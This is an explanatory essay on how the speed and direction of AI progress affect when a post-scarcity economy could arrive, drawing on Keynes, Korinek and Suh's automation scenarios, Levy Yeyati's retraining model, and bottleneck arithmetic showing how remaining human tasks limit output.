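# How the speed and direction of AI progress affect when post-scarcity could arrive

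## What post-scarcity means and what its date depends on

Post-scarcity is a theoretical condition in which an economy can meet everyone's material needs with very little human labour and at very low prices, though some goods stay scarce. Karl Marx wrote in the nineteenth century about machines cutting necessary labour to a minimum, and *Star Trek* later showed a society that had given up money. AI has revived the idea because machines able to do most human work would loosen the main limit on what an economy can produce, the supply of workers. The transition to post-scarcity would be the period in which machines take over most work.

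Many writers think the pace of AI progress affects when post-scarcity arrives and little else. Whether they are right depends partly on what "post-scarcity" means, and partly on how much else has to happen after machines become capable before, say, houses become cheap.

### Abundant goods still have prices

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, by the economist Anton Korinek (2024), describes the popular definition of post-scarcity as a state in which producers can make every good people need in great abundance and everyone can have it for free. Some enthusiasts add that supply and demand, or money itself, would then become obsolete. Korinek disagrees because economists call a good scarce whenever its price is above zero, and that price reflects a choice between uses of resources. A good can therefore be abundant in the everyday sense but still scarce to an economist. In his example,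 a hundred million dollars can pay for training a new AI system or for feeding hungry people in Africa, but not both. He expects such choices to remain however productive machines become.

He also doubts that a fall in all prices at once would mean much. Who gets what depends on the price of one good relative to another. Suppose a month's rent costs as much as 50 shirts. If robots cut the price of shirts to a tenth and the rent stays the same, it will cost as much as 500 shirts. Korinek thinks that computers, robots and human labour may become cheap relative to housing, energy and food. That is a problem for the popular definition, since housing, energy and food are among the needs a post-scarcity economy ought to cover. People could still afford them if incomes rose faster than their prices. But if labour gets cheaper, a household living on wages could find the rent harder to pay even in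 an economy that is, on average, far richer.

Which goods stay scarce depends mostly on whether anyone can make more of them. An advanced Nvidia AI chip cost around $60,000 in 2024, and Korinek was certain that the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. Nobody can make more land, although high land prices gave builders a reason to invent skyscrapers. Energy and raw materials fall in between, because better technology makes more of both available, but each additional unit still costs something to obtain. Patents and copyrights also create scarcity by keeping up the price of things that cost almost nothing to copy.

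The value of some goods depends on who made them or who else has them. People prize the original *Mona Lisa* over a near-perfect copy, partly for the status it confers. Parents may want a person to look after their children even if a machine would do it better. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes (1930) distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only if meeting them would put them above others. He thought relative needs might be insatiable. Post-scarcity can therefore only be about absolute needs, and its date depends on how many needs are counted as absolute.

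### Who promises abundance, and by when

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with good governance people could then "theoretically have anything else". He expected the cost of machine intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity, which is low but not zero.

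Altman has since forecast that AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030, and his rivals expect it sooner (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances beyond human control and comprehension (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He gave no date for it and called for limits on how fast AI may improve itself. In the same conversation, he said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, but that he cannot now say with any confidence what 2029 will bring (凤凰网, 2026, *山姆奥特曼最新访谈*).

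Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, is more specific about AI than about the economy. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "powerful AI" could be one or two years away, or considerably further out. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a stronger claim from the same essay, that AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years at most if the exponential trend continues. He grants that the trend is not certain to continue.

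In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, in a passage reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*. Those 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists. He was even less definite about economic growth. AI for Less Suffering, a site that catalogues such claims, records his figure of 20 percent a year for the developing world, which he called "a dream scenario" and perhaps a goal.

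So most of the precise dates are for AI, while the promises about living standards come with only a decade or no date at all. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises of this sort are set so far into an undefined future that nobody can verify them now, and that this vagueness helps keep investment coming. The criticism fits the promises about living standards better than the forecasts about AI. People will be able to check in 2030, at least roughly, whether AI has surpassed human intelligence, but they can't check a promise about living standards that has no date.

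The word "abundance" can also mean different things. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), finance chief Sarah Friar uses it for AI that keeps getting more capable, affordable and valuable to its users. AI is only one input to the economy, so housing can be expensive even when AI is cheap.

### From capability to access

Capable AI can make most people materially comfortable only if it does the work for less than a person costs, firms and households use it, total output rises, and people can obtain that output. Each step can take time, and so can developing the AI.

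Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do all human tasks, but definitions differ on whether physical work counts. Korinek's definition covers only intellectual tasks. He assumes separately that capable robots follow soon afterwards, and adds in a footnote that robots able to do any human task will probably take more than five years. AGI in his sense could therefore exist for a while before machines can do physical work such as laying bricks or bathing patients.

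A model's list price is only part of what it costs to use. At the end of July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent. Friar argues that customers should look at the cost of a successful outcome, including retries, oversight and errors. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $1 in model fees and $9 of a person's time for checking, and half the attempts succeed. Each success then costs $20. An 80 percent cut in the model's price would lower that only to $18.40, while raising the success rate to 90 percent would lower it to about $11. Physical supply matters too. In an interview that the Chinese writer 茄子 (2026) summarises in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, Altman named transistors and electricity as the main physical bottlenecks to abundant intelligence, and admitted that OpenAI had badly underestimated how much computing power it would need.

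Even a cheap and capable AI system may sit unused. Korinek notes that companies and customers have long-standing relationships with people, machines need practice to pick up unwritten knowledge, many clients do not trust machines, and the law reserves some posts, such as judge or company officer, for natural persons. He expects these obstacles to weaken with time but does not say how quickly. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reports in *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) that Altman thought in 2023 that GPT-4 would quickly reshape the software industry, but conceded three years later that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. Even with OpenAI's coding agent at hand, he still opened his emails and copied and pasted as he had for twenty years.

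Use does not translate directly into output either. A clinic with instant diagnoses can still operate on only as many patients as its theatres can hold, and any task that machines cannot yet do may limit output in the same way. Anyone relying on GDP figures to detect post-scarcity might also notice it late. According to 凤凰网, Altman said on the December podcast that AI would push prices down so much that GDP might even fall while the quality of ordinary life improved a great deal. GDP adds up what people pay, so a service that becomes nearly free can drop out of the total even as people use more of it. Statisticians try to correct for falling prices, with mixed success when the product itself keeps changing.

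The last condition is access, which is mostly a political matter. If machines do the work, income goes to whoever owns them. Korinek proposes giving a small share of the extra output to workers whose labour has lost value. This could leave everyone better off, but he expects political obstacles. Altman's optimism also depends on wide access. Once the technical problem of making AI pursue what people want is solved, he would focus on keeping superintelligence cheap and preventing any single person, company or country from controlling it.

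These delays can overlap, because firms adopt partly capable systems long before AGI and a government could decide in advance how to share the gains. OpenAI says wider use brings in the revenue that pays for better models, so slow adoption can also slow capability.

### Keynes's forecast for 2030

Keynes's essay is probably the best-known dated forecast of something like post-scarcity, and the hundred years it covers are almost over. Writing at the start of the Great Depression, Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high a century later. He thought the economic problem, meaning the struggle for subsistence, would be solved or close to it by then if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. He expected people to keep working about three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week, largely because they would be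 discontented with nothing to do.

A rise of four to eight times over a century needs annual growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, puts growth in output per person in the leading economies at about 2 percent a year since 1900, so the forecast came close to describing the ordinary course of the century. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, judges that the rich countries are on track to match or exceed it by 2030, despite a world war that broke one of Keynes's conditions. For Britain, Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, sets output beside working time:

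| Year | Real GDP per person (1931 = 100) | Hours worked per man per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 1951 | 143 | 2,333 |
| 1971 | 247 | 2,157 |
| 1991 | 377 | 2,044 |
| 2011 | 515 | 1,840 |
| Keynes's forecast for 2030 | 400 to 800 | 780 |

By 2011, Keynes's growth forecast was on course to be met. Even at the previous decade's slow growth rate of about 0.8 percent a year, output per person would reach roughly six times its 1931 level by 2031. But working hours fell by only a little over a quarter, while his forecast required a fall of more than two thirds.

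Economists have offered several explanations. People may have preferred more goods to more free time, especially as new goods appeared, or they may have worked to keep up with their neighbours, which would be an example of Keynes's relative needs. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* argues that hours stopped falling after the 1980s because the well-off took most of the productivity gains from then on. The British figures only partly support this. Men's hours fell by another tenth between 1981 and 2011, and Crafts finds that highly educated men, who had presumably done well in those decades, did slightly more paid work in 2014 than in 1974. If lack of money were the only reason hours stayed high, these men should have cut back.

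Crafts adds an explanation that others had missed, which is that people took most of their extra time away from paid work in old age and had to work and save in their middle years to pay for it. A 20-year-old man could expect fewer than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Over a lifetime, his time away from paid work rose by 58 percent, slightly more than the 53 percent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. Part of that time went on housework, so pure leisure grew by less than Keynes would have expected. A better estimate of the growth rate would not have corrected Keynes's mistake, because he was right about how much the economy could produce but misjudged what people would do with it.

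### Scenarios, forecasts and two kinds of uncertainty

Keynes made a forecast, a statement about what will probably happen, which can be checked against what did happen. A scenario describes a path the future might take, whether or not its author thinks it likely. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, gives policymakers five scenarios, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid take-off. It offers them as starting points for planning, with figures that show direction "rather than precise predictions". In the plateau scenario, progress has flattened by late 2026. That has not happened, but CFG never predicted that it would. A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if a particular scenario comes true.

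The scenarios that Korinek built with the economist Donghyun Suh separate two questions that people often confuse: how fast automation advances, and whether it eventually covers every task. In two of the scenarios, task difficulty has a limit, so machines eventually do every task, after 20 years in one and after 5 in the other. In another two, there are always some tasks that machines cannot do or that people choose not to hand over. One of these begins with a large burst of automation. In the other, automation advances slowly and output grows by about 2 percent a year, as it does now, a rate at which the economy doubles in 35 years. In the 20-year scenario, growth settles at 18 percent, and the economy doubles in a little over four years.

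Uncertainty about how the economy works is more serious than uncertainty about its growth rate, because an error about the rate changes when an outcome arrives, while an error about how the economy works can mean it never does. If Keynes had expected 2 percent annual growth and the actual rate had been 1 percent, an eightfold rise in living standards would have taken about 209 years instead of 105, but his description of life at that point could still have been right. If some necessary tasks always remain with people, however, full automation never arrives, no matter how fast AI improves, and faster progress means the economy sooner reaches the point where those tasks hold it back.

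## When a change of pace moves only the date

A change in the pace of AI progress moves only the date of post-scarcity if wages, prices, output and everything else of interest depend on how capable AI is at the time, and not on how long it took to get there. In that case, if progress runs twice as fast, the same events happen in the same order in half the time. Someone who in 2026 expected post-scarcity in 2060 should expect it in 2043 instead.

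Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same idea to history. If every historical process had sped up equally, history would have taken the same course, only sooner. But faster technology does little to make people think, learn or negotiate faster, so people in effect slow down relative to the technology.

To find out whether a conclusion depends on pace, one can list the processes that affect it and ask which would speed up along with AI. If they all would, pace changes only the date. The same is true if the conclusion is about a final state that the economy reaches whatever path it takes. In other cases, a faster pace may also change the outcome.

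### How doublings turn into dates

AI forecasts often assume that capability doubles at regular intervals. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the difficulty of the tasks AI models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. They calculate that six more years at that rate would make AI over 1,000 times as capable.

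A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, the wait is 70 months, or 5.8 years. If each takes four months, it is 40 months, or 3.3 years. The wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the length of each one, so a 50% error in either one changes the wait by the same amount.

| Doublings needed | Increase in capability | Years at 7 months each | Years at 4 months each |
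|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 times | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| 15 | about 33,000 times | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 11.7 | 6.7 |

The number of doublings is probably harder to estimate. Past data give a doubling time, but nobody knows what test score would mean an AI could do every paid job. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is not yet known whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

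Slower processes, such as adoption by firms, already weaken the link between pace and date. Suppose firms need five years to put a new capability to use, however quickly it arrived, and start only once the ten doublings are complete. The total wait is then 10.8 years at the slower pace and 8.3 years at the faster one. Cutting the doubling time by 43 percent shortens the wait by only 23 percent.

### Conclusions that hold at any pace

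The argument that pace affects only when post-scarcity arrives has three premises. The first is that AI progress continues. The second is that it reaches full automation, the point at which machines can do every paid task at least as cheaply as people can. The third is that no other process with its own timetable affects the result.

Some conclusions barely depend on that last premise, because they are about where the economy ends up. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers will eventually be able to do any work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. It separates work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy and food, from work that doesn't need to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as hospitality or the arts. It proves that computers eventually do all the essential work, sometimes alongside people.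 From then on, a worker's labor is worth at most the computing power needed to replace it.

This caps the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, at human brains' share of the economy's total computing power, brains included. Restrepo puts a brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all of today's computers together at about 10²¹. At the lower figure, eight billion brains come to roughly 10²⁶, about 100,000 times as much as the computers. The cap falls to a half when computers match the brains, and to 1 percent when they have 99 times as much computing power. That drop takes between six and seven doublings of the computers' power, and the cap at each step is the same whether the doublings take three years or thirty.

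*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Once AI can do every essential task alone, the scarce resource is the physical equipment it runs on and operates. The owners of that equipment eventually receive nearly all income, so wages distribute little of it. If this is right, a fully automated society needs another way to distribute income, whether full automation comes in 2035 or 2085.

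### The race between automation and capital

Wages on the way there are much more sensitive to pace. Korinek and Suh (2024) show this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, using a model in which one other process matters, the accumulation of capital. They divide all human work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the computing power a machine would need to do each one. Computing power grows exponentially, and at any moment machines can do every task below a rising complexity threshold. In their simulations the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so doing more of one task makes up only poorly for doing less of another.

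Automating one more task affects wages in two ways. If machines are plentiful, giving them a task that used to take up scarce labour raises output, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. But the workers who used to do the task crowd into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. The first effect is stronger while machines do few tasks, and the second is stronger once they do most of them. The turning point comes later when the economy has more capital. Since building up capital takes years of saving, wages depend on whether saving keeps pace with automation.

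The same amount of automation can raise or lower wages, depending on how long it takes. Suppose that capital grows by 5 percent a year, so that the economy has 63 percent more of it after 10 years and 165 percent more after 20. Suppose also that the share of tasks done by machines rises from 61 percent, Korinek and Suh's starting position, to 85 percent. According to their equations, wages will be 20 percent higher than at the start if this takes 20 years, and 43 percent lower if it takes 10. AI can do the same things in both cases, but in the faster one the economy has had less time to build the machines that make the remaining workers productive. The example exaggerates the difference somewhat, because rapid automation makes capital more profitable and so encourages people to invest more.

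The long-run results are starker. Suppose that human work has no upper limit of complexity, so that some tasks always remain for people, and that machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining tasks each year. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas give these outcomes:

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in output per year | Long-run growth in wages per year | Long-run labour share |
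|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| more than 18% | 18% | none, after a collapse | 0% |

(The paper gives the labour share as one, not zero, for rates between 9 and 18 percent. This must be a slip, since wages in that range grow more slowly than output.)

When the automation rate is below 9 percent, a change of pace affects almost only the date at which wages reach a given level. If automation is five times as fast, wages also grow five times as fast, and workers reach a given level of pay in about a fifth of the time, although they get a smaller share of the total. Above 9 percent, faster automation reduces wages. It also no longer adds to long-run growth, because the economy can't build capital any faster. Above 18 percent, automation permanently outpaces capital, and wages collapse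 and stay down even though some tasks still need people. These thresholds depend on how productive capital is and how willing people are to save, so 9 and 18 percent shouldn't be taken as estimates for a real country.

"Collapse" here means that wages fall to what people would earn in an economy with no machines, which on these numbers is 64 percent below the starting wage. Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before, since they could separate from the AI economy and produce things the way they used to. The two results are compatible because the economy before AGI in his model contains only workers and no machinery. Real workers already depend on machinery for much of their pay, and the AI economy would compete with them for that machinery.

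### Whether human work has an upper limit

Wages follow very different paths in Korinek and Suh's four scenarios. In the slow one that resembles today's economy, machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and wages rise roughly in step with output. In two others, machines eventually do every task. If that takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes 5 years, wages collapse after about three. In both cases people end up earning no more than the machines that can replace them, so the faster pace changes only the date of that final state.

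Wages also collapse early in the scenario that begins with a burst of automation but always leaves some tasks to people. But saving continues, and around year nine there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, so wages start to rise. An early collapse in wages would therefore not prove that full automation was coming.

The importance of pace therefore depends partly on whether human work has an upper limit. The argument for a limit is that human brains have finite computing capacity. The argument against it is that people keep inventing new kinds of work. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, the blogger lydianottingham quotes the reply that new jobs mostly recombine old mental steps. Writing prompts for AI, for example, is a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, typing it, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If so, a long list of new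 job titles would be poor evidence that machines will always leave something for people to do.

lydianottingham also raises a problem with the slow path itself. If wages keep rising, firms have more and more reason to automate the work that people still do. Korinek and Suh treat the speed of automation as given, so nothing in their model makes it respond to wages. In reality it probably would respond, and an economy that started out at a comfortable pace might not stay there.

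In one extension of the model, Korinek and Suh add something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which accounts for a tenth of output. Even at today's slow pace of automation, wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. This happens whether or not human work has an upper limit, as long as the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking towards zero, so the pace of automation again mainly determines when it happens. In another extension, machines also do research, and the resulting technological progress makes wages grow again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter but don't combine them in one model, so it isn't clear which would be stronger.

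A government could also choose the pace. Korinek and Suh simulate one that tries to maximise wage growth in the 20-year scenario. It lets automation proceed for the first 14 years, then holds it back, and wages keep growing exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually forgoes almost everything it could have produced. For anyone who wants post-scarcity soon, Korinek's alternative of giving workers a small share of the extra output looks better, if governments can manage it.

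### Why a fast transition can cost more

Faster adoption can do damage even if the economy ends up with the same technology. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, fixes the amount of work that machines will eventually take over and varies only how quickly firms adopt them. People who lose their jobs have to retrain, but instructors and training places are limited. While the queue is short, doubling the number of people in retraining roughly doubles the number who complete it, but once the queue is long, additional people mostly wait. Those who finish enter their new occupations alongside many others, which temporarily lowers wages there. The long waits and lower wages make it more attractive to give up on finding work and to claim disability insurance or retire.

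Levy Yeyati compares a slow path, on which adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its final level, with a fast path, on which it takes 4.4 years. Job losses on the slow path peak at 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, and he sets retraining capacity to match that peak. On the fast path the peak is more than three times as high, and the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8 percent to 26 percent. He calibrated the model to give 8 percent on the slow path, in line with data on displaced workers, so the informative result is the size of the increase.

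Faster adoption also brings productivity gains sooner. In Levy Yeyati's calculation, for society to break even on the faster path, full adoption would have to raise labour productivity by a further 7.2 percent, counting the value of free time to people who stop working, or 12 percent, counting only market output. Any technology that could bring about post-scarcity would easily exceed both figures, and the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32 percent higher by 2030. But displaced workers bear most of the losses while the whole economy shares the gains, and the calculation gives those workers no extra weight.

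He also finds that firms may automate too early. Each person who loses a job at the peak lengthens the queue, which costs the others in it about 1.3 years of average earnings. The firm that laid the person off doesn't pay that cost, so it can profit from automating when society would be better off if it waited. Slowing down helps less where retraining capacity is very small, because many workers give up even on the slow path.

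The model assumes that there are jobs to retrain for. As the economy approaches full automation, fewer of those jobs remain, and leaving the labour force early matters less if everyone else is about to leave too. Levy Yeyati's results therefore apply to the transition and don't show that a fast path leads to a worse form of post-scarcity. Still, a transition that pushes a quarter of displaced workers out of the labour force could easily affect what voters will support next.

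How abruptly people lose work may also depend on what limits AI. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is scarce, machines take over each kind of work gradually, as it becomes worth using computing power on it, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and only the right algorithm is missing, employment in a task drops as soon as somebody finds one. Automating the last task that a group of workers had to themselves always causes a sudden drop in their wages. The final state is the same in both cases, but people have time to move to other work only when the change is gradual.

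### Institutions with their own calendars

Forethought asks what the last century would have been like at ten times the speed. In that century, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. If people had sped up as well, he would have had as much time to think as he really did. If they hadn't, it would have been as though everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the Americans would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

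This thought experiment can't show how far behind institutions would fall. O'Neill and colleagues trace the general worry to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who observed more than a century ago that technology changes faster than institutions. For example, in a country that votes every five years, ten doublings of seven months each take 5.8 years, so at least one election must happen along the way. At four months each, they take 3.3 years and could all happen under one government that voters chose before the doublings began.

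For post-scarcity, the most important political decision is probably who gets the output. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in public companies. If machines replace labour before a government changes who owns capital or how it taxes the owners, the distribution of income will come to resemble the distribution of wealth. Growiec and colleagues also predict that capital owners would lobby to keep a basic income growing more slowly than their own revenue. A government that acts late may therefore face richer opponents. In that case, faster AI progress could leave many people without access to abundance for a long time, even if slower progress would have produced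 the same machines.

Forethought argues that if decisions are hard to reverse, having less time to make them can change the outcome permanently. It does not argue that fast progress is worse than slow progress overall. Slower progress would make people who are poor or ill now wait longer for help.

### Whether AI would speed up everything else

AI could also speed up the slower processes. Robots could build factories, AI tutors could retrain workers, and AI advisers could help governments keep up. If everything sped up by the same factor, the pace of AI progress would again affect only the date of post-scarcity.

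The reply works best for capital. The stock of machines doubles in 14 years at 5 percent annual growth, and in about four at the 18 percent that Korinek and Suh find after full automation. But capital grows that quickly only once machines do most of the work, which is late in the transition, and in both scenarios with full automation, wages collapse before automation is complete. Even afterwards, Growiec and colleagues expect physical equipment to grow more slowly than the other inputs to production.

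Retraining is harder to speed up. To keep pace with job losses on Levy Yeyati's fast path, the retraining system would need more than three times as much capacity, in place before the peak. AI tutors might provide much of this cheaply, but people would still need time to learn, and tutors wouldn't help much with other limits, such as getting credentials or moving house.

Political decisions are probably the hardest to speed up. Forethought expects AI advisers to help significantly, but thinks the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions will still limit good decisions. Some problems will also arrive before people have a superintelligence they can trust to solve them. And some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only in advance, presumably because whoever ends up with the power will have less reason to share it. AI can also hardly speed up generational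 change, and Korinek expects trust in machines to grow partly that way, as younger people who are comfortable with AI services replace older ones who aren't.

Partial acceleration would still help. If technology moves ten times as fast and governments decide three times as fast, they face a bit more than three times as much change per decision, rather than ten. Some preparation can also start early. Forethought suggests building AI tools for decision-making now and removing rules that make it needlessly hard for governments to use them. But the reply doesn't establish the original claim, which holds only if all the relevant processes speed up equally and at the same time.

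### When "later" becomes "never"

Everything so far has assumed that progress continues. A plateau, whether from a shortage of power, chips and data or from something else, can prevent post-scarcity from ever arriving, not just delay it.

A plateau can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary slowdown. Suppose that each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, starting from seven months. Ten doublings then take about 15 years instead of 5.8. Now suppose instead that each seven-month period brings 20 percent less progress than the one before, so that AI gains one doubling, then 0.8 of a doubling, then 0.64. These gains never add up to more than five doublings, so if full automation needs ten, it never arrives. Yet in the second seven-month period, the two paths differ by only about 0.03 of a doubling, which is far too little to measure.

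A plateau changes the final state as well as the date. Growiec and colleagues consider an economy in which AI can do some essential tasks but never the rest. At first, AI raises output a lot, and its owners' share of income rises. Then the tasks that still need people limit total output. Workers move into those tasks, and their labour becomes scarce and well paid. In the long run, workers still receive a substantial share of income through wages, and inequality falls back towards its level before AI.

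Post-scarcity could still arrive if AI progress plateaued before full automation, because it allows for a small amount of human labour. If machines could grow food, build houses and care for the sick, most material needs might be cheap to meet even if people still had to serve as judges and priests. But if machines could do all office work and couldn't lay bricks, housing could stay expensive for as long as the plateau lasted.

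## Which work is automated first, and why the order matters

The date of post-scarcity depends on both the speed of AI progress and its direction, meaning which tasks machines learn first. Two countries could reach full automation in the same year, but one that automated legal work first could spend the decade before with free legal advice and unaffordable homes, while one that started with construction could have the reverse.

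### What direction means

Cognitive work can be done remotely with a computer, while physical work needs a person or a machine on site. AI has so far advanced mostly in cognitive work. This fits what roboticists call Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that evolution improved human walking, dexterity and vision over millions of years but did nothing comparable for chess or difficult mathematics, so human ability in chess and mathematics is easier for machines to beat.

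If the pattern lasts, software and advice will become cheap early and housing and personal care late, which is the less useful order for a household. Suppose a household spends 5 percent of its budget on software, entertainment and professional advice, and 60 percent on housing, food, transport and care. It would save 5 percent of its budget if everything in the first group became free, but 12 percent if everything in the second became a fifth cheaper. Health may be an exception, because finding a treatment is largely cognitive work and many drugs are cheap to copy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that AI research on diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's could do more for human well-being than any effect on economic growth.

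Direction also includes whether AI replaces workers or assists them. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) explains that radiologists do more than read scans, and that automating 75 percent of the tasks in a job can make the other 25 percent more valuable. Jones expects Uber drivers to do worse, because AI can take over everything they do.

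Prices fall much further when AI replaces people than when it assists them. If AI does three quarters of the work in a $100 service for nothing, the price drops to $25. It stays there until a machine can do the last quarter, or rises to $50 if the remaining workers' pay doubles. Firms may also choose to have AI assist workers rather than replace them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) examines this choice for computer-vision tasks. In most of the set-ups it covers, increasing data, computing power and model size together by a given percentage improves performance by a smaller percentage, so removing the last errors can cost more than paying a person to catch them.

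Tasks also differ in how easily anyone can check the result. AI has begun to solve long-open mathematical problems, yet *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compares watching an AI run a small shop to watching a child with a lemonade stand. A likely reason is that a computer can check a proof or test a program in seconds, so developers can let a model make huge numbers of attempts and reward the ones that work. Nobody can score a day in a kindergarten this way, because the effects may take years to show and parents disagree about what counts as a good result.

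Some physical work is easier to check than some cognitive work. For example, it is easier to tell whether boxes are on the correct shelf than whether someone negotiated a business deal well. Some warehouse work could therefore become cheap before some office work.

Investment may partly correct uneven automation across tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines improve as they gather data. If tasks are poor substitutes for one another, more capital goes to the tasks with little data, because they hold back the rest of the economy, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks are somewhat better substitutes, more capital may go to the tasks machines already do well. Those tasks then produce more data, and automation could in principle stay confined to a few tasks.

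### How the remaining work limits output

A bottleneck task is one that the economy still needs but machines can't yet do. To see how strongly such tasks limit output, suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers with one on each task, and no machines or land. Each worker produces one unit, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the value that Korinek and Suh use.

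With that elasticity, total output equals 1 divided by the average of 1/amount across all tasks. Every amount starts at 1, so output also starts at 1. The average speed of a journey over equal stretches of road follows the same rule. If a traveller could cross 40 of 100 stretches instantly, the other 60 would still take as long as before.

If AI now does 40 of the tasks for free and in unlimited amounts, those tasks add almost nothing to the average, because one divided by an enormous number is practically zero. The result then depends on what the 40 people who used to do these tasks work on instead.

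- If they don't move to other work, each of the other 60 tasks still adds 1. The average over all 100 tasks is 0.6, and output is 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.
- If they all move, each remaining task has 100 ÷ 60, or 1.67, workers and adds 1 ÷ 1.67, or 0.6. The average is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and output is 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8.

For other numbers, let β be the share of work that becomes free and σ the elasticity. In this simple economy, the formulas in Jones and Tonetti come to:

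- workers stay put: output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − β))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))
- workers move: output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − β))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

At an elasticity of 0.5, the exponents are 1 and 2. If 90 percent of work is free, 1 ÷ (1 − β) is 10, so the limit is 10¹ = 10 when workers stay put and 10² = 100 when they move.

| Share of work made free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
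|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 11 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

In every column, raising the share of work automated from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by as much as raising it from 0 to 90 percent. An economy can therefore automate most of its work and still have most of the gains ahead of it.

Jones and Tonetti apply the version in which nobody moves to the United States. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so at an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work for free, and that this work accounts for a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by 19 percent. (The paper prints 18, but its formula gives 19, which is also the figure that Conversable Economist quotes from Jones's later article.)

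A 19 percent rise is very small for the automation of all paid cognitive work, largely because the calculation assumes that former office workers do no other work. If they doubled the labour available for physical work, with no additional capital, the same reasoning would give a rise of about 48 percent. But that higher figure assumes that an accountant, for example, can become as good an electrician as anyone now in the trade.

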